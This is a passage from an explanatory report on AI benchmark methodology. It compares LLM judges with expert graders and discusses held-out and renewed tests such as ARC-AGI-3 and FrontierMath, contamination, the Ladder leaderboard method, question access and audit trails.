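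Ranking models requires much less agreement, because individual differences average out over many tasks. Arnal and colleagues found that 150 tasks would have been enough to rank the six models, and that the ten harshest and ten most lenient experts ranked them almost identically. A tester who needs only the average score should usually spend a fixed budget on more answers with one grader each, and have two graders score a few of them to measure disagreement.

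Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the whole dataset. Its ranking of the answers agreed with an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. The researchers call this an artefact, because DeepSeek rated strong models higher and weak models lower than the experts did. This explanation is incomplete, because they compared the order of the answers, and stretching a scale doesn't change the order. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek's grades contain less random variation than any one person's.

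The judge's average grades were still wrong by different amounts for different models. This table gives the share of checklist points that the answers covered, in percent:

| Model | Experts | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 61.9 | 61.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 51.1 | −7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5 | 39.9 | −7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9 | 34.5 | −8.4 |
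| Mistral Large | 37.8 | 27.2 | −10.6 |

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, but it put Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 at 9.9 points instead of 3.5. A tester who measured how strictly the judge graded Fable 5 and applied the same correction to Mistral Large's score would still be almost 10 points off.

People also get tired, misread instructions and, like Arena's voters, reward style. Experts are more likely to notice a confident mistake, but few people are qualified to grade the hardest tasks, and those who are may not be available when the next model comes out. Arnal and colleagues expect to lose access to EuroExec's original experts. They would then be unable to add new models without repeating the whole study, and a different group of experts would give somewhat different scores.

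## Held-out and renewed tests

Better grading doesn't help if a model was trained on the test questions. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the tester withholds from the models' developers. Developers then can't train on the questions, and they can't keep adjusting a model until its score on them rises unless the tester reports a score after every change.

### What secrecy can't fix

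Keeping test questions secret doesn't correct a judge's bias towards long answers or make a trivia quiz measure reasoning. Test settings also affect scores as much as they do on a public test. ARC-AGI-3, made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% on private games in a standard harness and 98.6% in a harness with OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's reasoning between moves.

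Scores also depend on the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline's move count by the model's and squares the result, so a model that finishes every level but takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%.

Keeping a test secret also doesn't stop developers from training on similar material. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how this could work on the two earlier versions of the test, which used coloured-grid puzzles. A developer has a model invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this up to millions of times. The private puzzles are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, even though none has leaked.

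The foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour names for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but it could have learned the colour names from the public puzzles alone. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are designed to differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of practice less useful.

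Even when a test's questions are secret, their answers may already be published. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard maths problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed.

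### Four ways to keep questions new

| Form | Example in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | 55 ARC-AGI-3 games for the foundation's contest | Models that run only on their developers' servers can't take part |
| Public and private parts | FrontierMath, with 12 of 338 problems public | The parts may differ in difficulty |
| Regular renewal | LiveCodeBench, which dates its coding problems | Each batch soon becomes training material |
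| Generated on demand | A contest that creates new neural networks for its final ranking | Developers can practise on the same kind of question |

In the ARC Prize contest, teams submit programs instead of answers. The winning programs can run offline, so the puzzles don't have to go to a model developer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the best team scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, the version before ARC-AGI-3, up from 24.03% a year earlier. For commercial models, the foundation has a separate "semi-private" set of 55 ARC-AGI-3 games.

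One renewed test, LiveCodeBench, groups coding problems by date so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of 10 recent ones, according to a result cited by Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Chance can't explain that gap, though the recent problems may also have been harder.

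Another approach is to publish questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. In the first runs, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI notes that, as of October 29, no tested model had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, so none could have learned a solution in training. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before their cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but it makes the test smaller and probably leaves the hardest problems.

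Tests generated on demand avoid the wait for new questions. *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a thread on the contest site AIcrowd, describes a contest whose entries analyse small neural networks. For the final ranking, the organisers generate new networks from secret random seeds and rerun the entries on them. They choose how many networks to use once they know the finalists, to tell close entries apart. Generating tests on demand works only where a program can produce both the question and the answer, which rules out most tasks that need a human or model judge.

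### Reading the gap between two scores

Suppose a model scores 90% on a public set and 82% on a held-out one, with 500 questions in each. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points

The 95% interval for the 8-point gap therefore runs from about 4 to 12 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. With only 50 held-out questions, the interval would run from about −3 to 19.

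The interval shows that the gap is real, but the held-out questions may be harder. The foundation meant the public and private evaluation sets in the first version of its test to be equally hard, but later found evidence that the public set was easier. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists small samples, contamination, overfitting and a real difference in difficulty as possible causes, without settling on one.

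Even a benchmark's makers can change their view of which set is harder. The April 2026 report describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as materially easier than the private ones. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to do worse on them. Equal scores on public and held-out games would be reassuring if the public games were easier, but if they were harder, equal scores could mean that the model had practised on them.

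As with the ImageNet programs, another model's drop can serve as a control for difficulty. The best control is a model that can't have seen the public questions, for example because its training data ended before they appeared. Suppose such a model falls from 70% on the public set to 64% on the held-out one. Subtracting its 6-point drop from the tested model's 8-point drop leaves 2 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −5 to 9 points, so there is no longer clear evidence of contamination.

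But the control should be about as strong as the model under test, because harder questions usually take more points from a model in the middle of the scale than from one near the top. The change in log-odds that lowers a score from 70% to 64% would lower a score of 90% only to about 87%, leaving about 5 of the 8 points unexplained. Good controls are hard to find for the newest models, since models too old to have seen the questions are usually weaker.

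People can also serve as a control. The foundation has ten members of the public try each ARC-AGI-3 game for the first time, and keeps only games that at least two of them solve completely. If people did equally well on the public and private sets, a model's lower score on the private set would be more suspicious, though it wouldn't be proof, because models and people find different things hard.

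FrontierMath offers an unusual check, because OpenAI has most of the problems and Epoch AI holds back the rest. The GPT-5.2 Pro results are from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the test:

| Model | Part of the test | Problems OpenAI has with solutions | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
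| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions, they should have scored higher on the problems OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. On Tier 4 they scored much lower, probably because the held-out problems are easier, and that difference in difficulty could also hide a small unfair advantage. On Tiers 1–3 they scored higher on the problems OpenAI has, but with only 53 held-out problems, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. Models from other companies would be the natural control for difficulty, because their developers have neither set.

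### The Ladder

A held-out test can also become less reliable with repeated submissions, because submitters learn something about the hidden answers from each score. They can therefore use the scores of random answer sheets to combine them into a high-scoring one, even when the questions are secret. Contest sites usually respond by limiting how often people can submit.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes releasing less information instead. The leaderboard shows a participant's best score so far, which changes only when a new submission beats it by a set margin. Suppose the best score is 80% and the margin is one point. A submission that scores 62% or 80.6% leaves the displayed score at 80%. One that scores 81.4% raises it to 81%, because the method also rounds to a multiple of the margin.

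With a one-point margin, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Every other reply just repeats the old score. This limits the number of different histories of feedback, and so the number of ways in which a participant can adapt to the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin and with high probability:

error ≤ constant × (log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

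Here n is the number of test questions, k is the number of submissions, and the error is the gap between the displayed score and the true score of the best submission so far. The result holds even if the participant uses all the earlier replies to design each submission, which ordinary error bars assume nobody does. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √(k / n), so four times as many submissions can double it. With 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 400 raises the Ladder's limit on the error by only a few percent.

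However, the guarantee is weak for tests of realistic size. For 1,000 submissions on 4,000 questions, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability only that the error is below about 22 points, even with the best margin. The method does much better in simulation. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard with random submissions, the ordinary one soon became badly wrong. The Ladder's error was no larger than the amount by which the best random submission beat chance, which is under 3 points for 1,000 submissions. The same number could inflate a score on an ordinary leaderboard by about 15 points.

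The attack fails because records become rare. If an attacker submits 1,000 random sheets, only seven or eight will set a new record, and the attacker learns almost nothing from the rest.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that calculates it from the submissions. It accepts a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, a new model gets 60 questions right that the old one missed, and misses 45 that the old one got right. The gain is 1.5 points and the standard error is about 1.0, so the leaderboard shows the new score. If the new model had missed 52 questions that the old one got right, the gain would be only 0.8 points, and the leaderboard would keep the old score.

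They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the ranking barely changed. Since that contest had little overfitting, the test shows that the Ladder doesn't damage a ranking that was already sound. The evidence that it prevents inflated scores comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

A participant with several accounts can get around the limit on feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many questions as one. A company that submits versions of a model under different names would have the same advantage. Blum and Hardt solve this by running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each participant.

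The method can't protect a public benchmark, because developers can score their own models on it as often as they like. The simplest alternative for a private benchmark is to report a score only once. Since 2025, the ARC Prize contest has shown teams their semi-private scores while the contest is open and reported private scores after it closes. Teams also have to publish their code before they get an official private score.

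### Who can see the questions

Testing a commercial model normally requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can log all of them there, which makes leaks a bigger problem than in human exams, where a student remembers only a few questions.

ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, and it leaves web search off because searches could expose the games. It still calls the set semi-private because some leakage is possible over time. Outsiders cannot check whether a developer has honored such an agreement.

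The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of exposure. This sign is hard to interpret because the gap also narrows when a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

The two scores for an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2 must be within 3 points of each other. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private set has 120 tasks. If those were a random sample, a score of 80% would by itself have a standard error of 3.7 points, so a legitimate submission could easily fail the check by chance.

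A benchmark's funder may also have access to its problems. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, many of the mathematicians who had written problems for it didn't know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributors.

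Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the scores above give no clear sign that it did. But OpenAI could use the problems to compare versions of its models during development, which its rivals couldn't do. The held-out part, though small, is therefore the fairer basis for comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these made up 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. By then, labs had been quoting scores on the test for more than a year, and few outsiders could have noticed the errors.

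Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them, though. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks in the test's public part were broken. The top model had already scored 80.3% on that part, so at least a tenth of the tasks there were broken ones that it had passed.

### What renewal costs

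Good new questions are expensive to produce. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a game studio, wrote its own game engine and ran test sessions three days a week in San Francisco. When it launched the games in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, so the test could measure further progress by models in that set-up for only about six months. The foundation plans to release a new version about once a year.

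The tests are also expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost between about $17,000 and $48,000 at most settings, well above the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's current policy. Its attempt at the 68 Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000. These prices make testers reluctant to repeat a run, and ARC Prize publishes the result of only one, so readers can't tell how much the score would change on another run.

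### Openness without disclosure

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions, answer key and scoring details private, while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They base this on the SAT, the American college admission test. Its publisher guards the live questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores work.

They also use economic theory to argue that some uncertainty is useful. If developers don't know how much each skill will count, they have to work on all of them instead of only the one with the largest weight. The argument depends on developers mainly trying to game the test. If they respond to a published weight by improving a skill that users need, hiding the weight could do harm.

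Ganhotra proposes a more practical rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the test and what they removed, which unstated details the grading requires, what they did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, they should give a separate score for that part.

SWE-bench Pro shows why the separate score would be useful. OpenAI published the share of tasks that are broken but not which ones, so nobody else can recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks and see whether the models' order changes.

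Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal tests. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on its Expert-SWE test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't explain how OpenAI had made or checked the tasks. A company could report the number of tasks, the reviewers' qualifications and the share of tasks the reviewers rejected without revealing any questions. Readers would still have to take the company's word for these details, so an audit trail is much stronger when an outsider has seen the questions.

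Outside evaluators need some independence from the companies they test. NIST, which has tested face recognition software for years, publishes detailed results but keeps its test images secret, often even after an evaluation ends. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI labs, but it discloses them, gives donors no access to private games, and has three academics review its methods, though not each result.

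Testers could also publish the results of every submission, as critics of Arena proposed for private variants there. ARC Prize commits to publishing results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release. Its policy doesn't cover models that are never released, so a company could test several versions and release only the best. ARC Prize discourages this by telling developers not to use its tests as a development tool. Even publishing just the number of versions tested would help, because readers could then allow for luck. On a 500-question test, picking the best of ten equally good versions that score around 82% can raise the score by up to about 2.6 points through luck.

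### Do the scores predict anything?

A secret, well-audited test may still be a poor guide to how a model will perform at work. Predictive validity is how well scores predict a later result that people care about. The SAT's publisher measures it by comparing students' scores with their later college grades.

Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank AI agents partly by how well their results carry over to new conditions. They propose three tests of increasing difficulty: new scenarios of the same kind, a different kind of equipment, and the same requests with different wording or irrelevant details. As evidence that results can fail to carry over, they cite a 149-team contest for industrial maintenance agents. On the planning track, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for the 20 teams compared, and hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average.

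A correlation of 0.69 means that the public ranking was a useful but far from decisive guide to the hidden ranking. Ties account for part of the shortfall, because the 20 teams had only eight different public scores. The 11.3-point drop may reflect harder hidden tasks, since there was no control to rule this out. On the track where agents had to carry out the work, the correlation was −0.13, but with 13 teams the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, too wide to support any conclusion.

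These figures compare one test with another, so they are weaker evidence than the SAT studies. An equivalent study for a coding benchmark would give several models real tasks at a company, without telling reviewers which model wrote the code, and count how much of the work they accept. The study would need many models or large differences between them. With 20 models, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.1 to 0.8.
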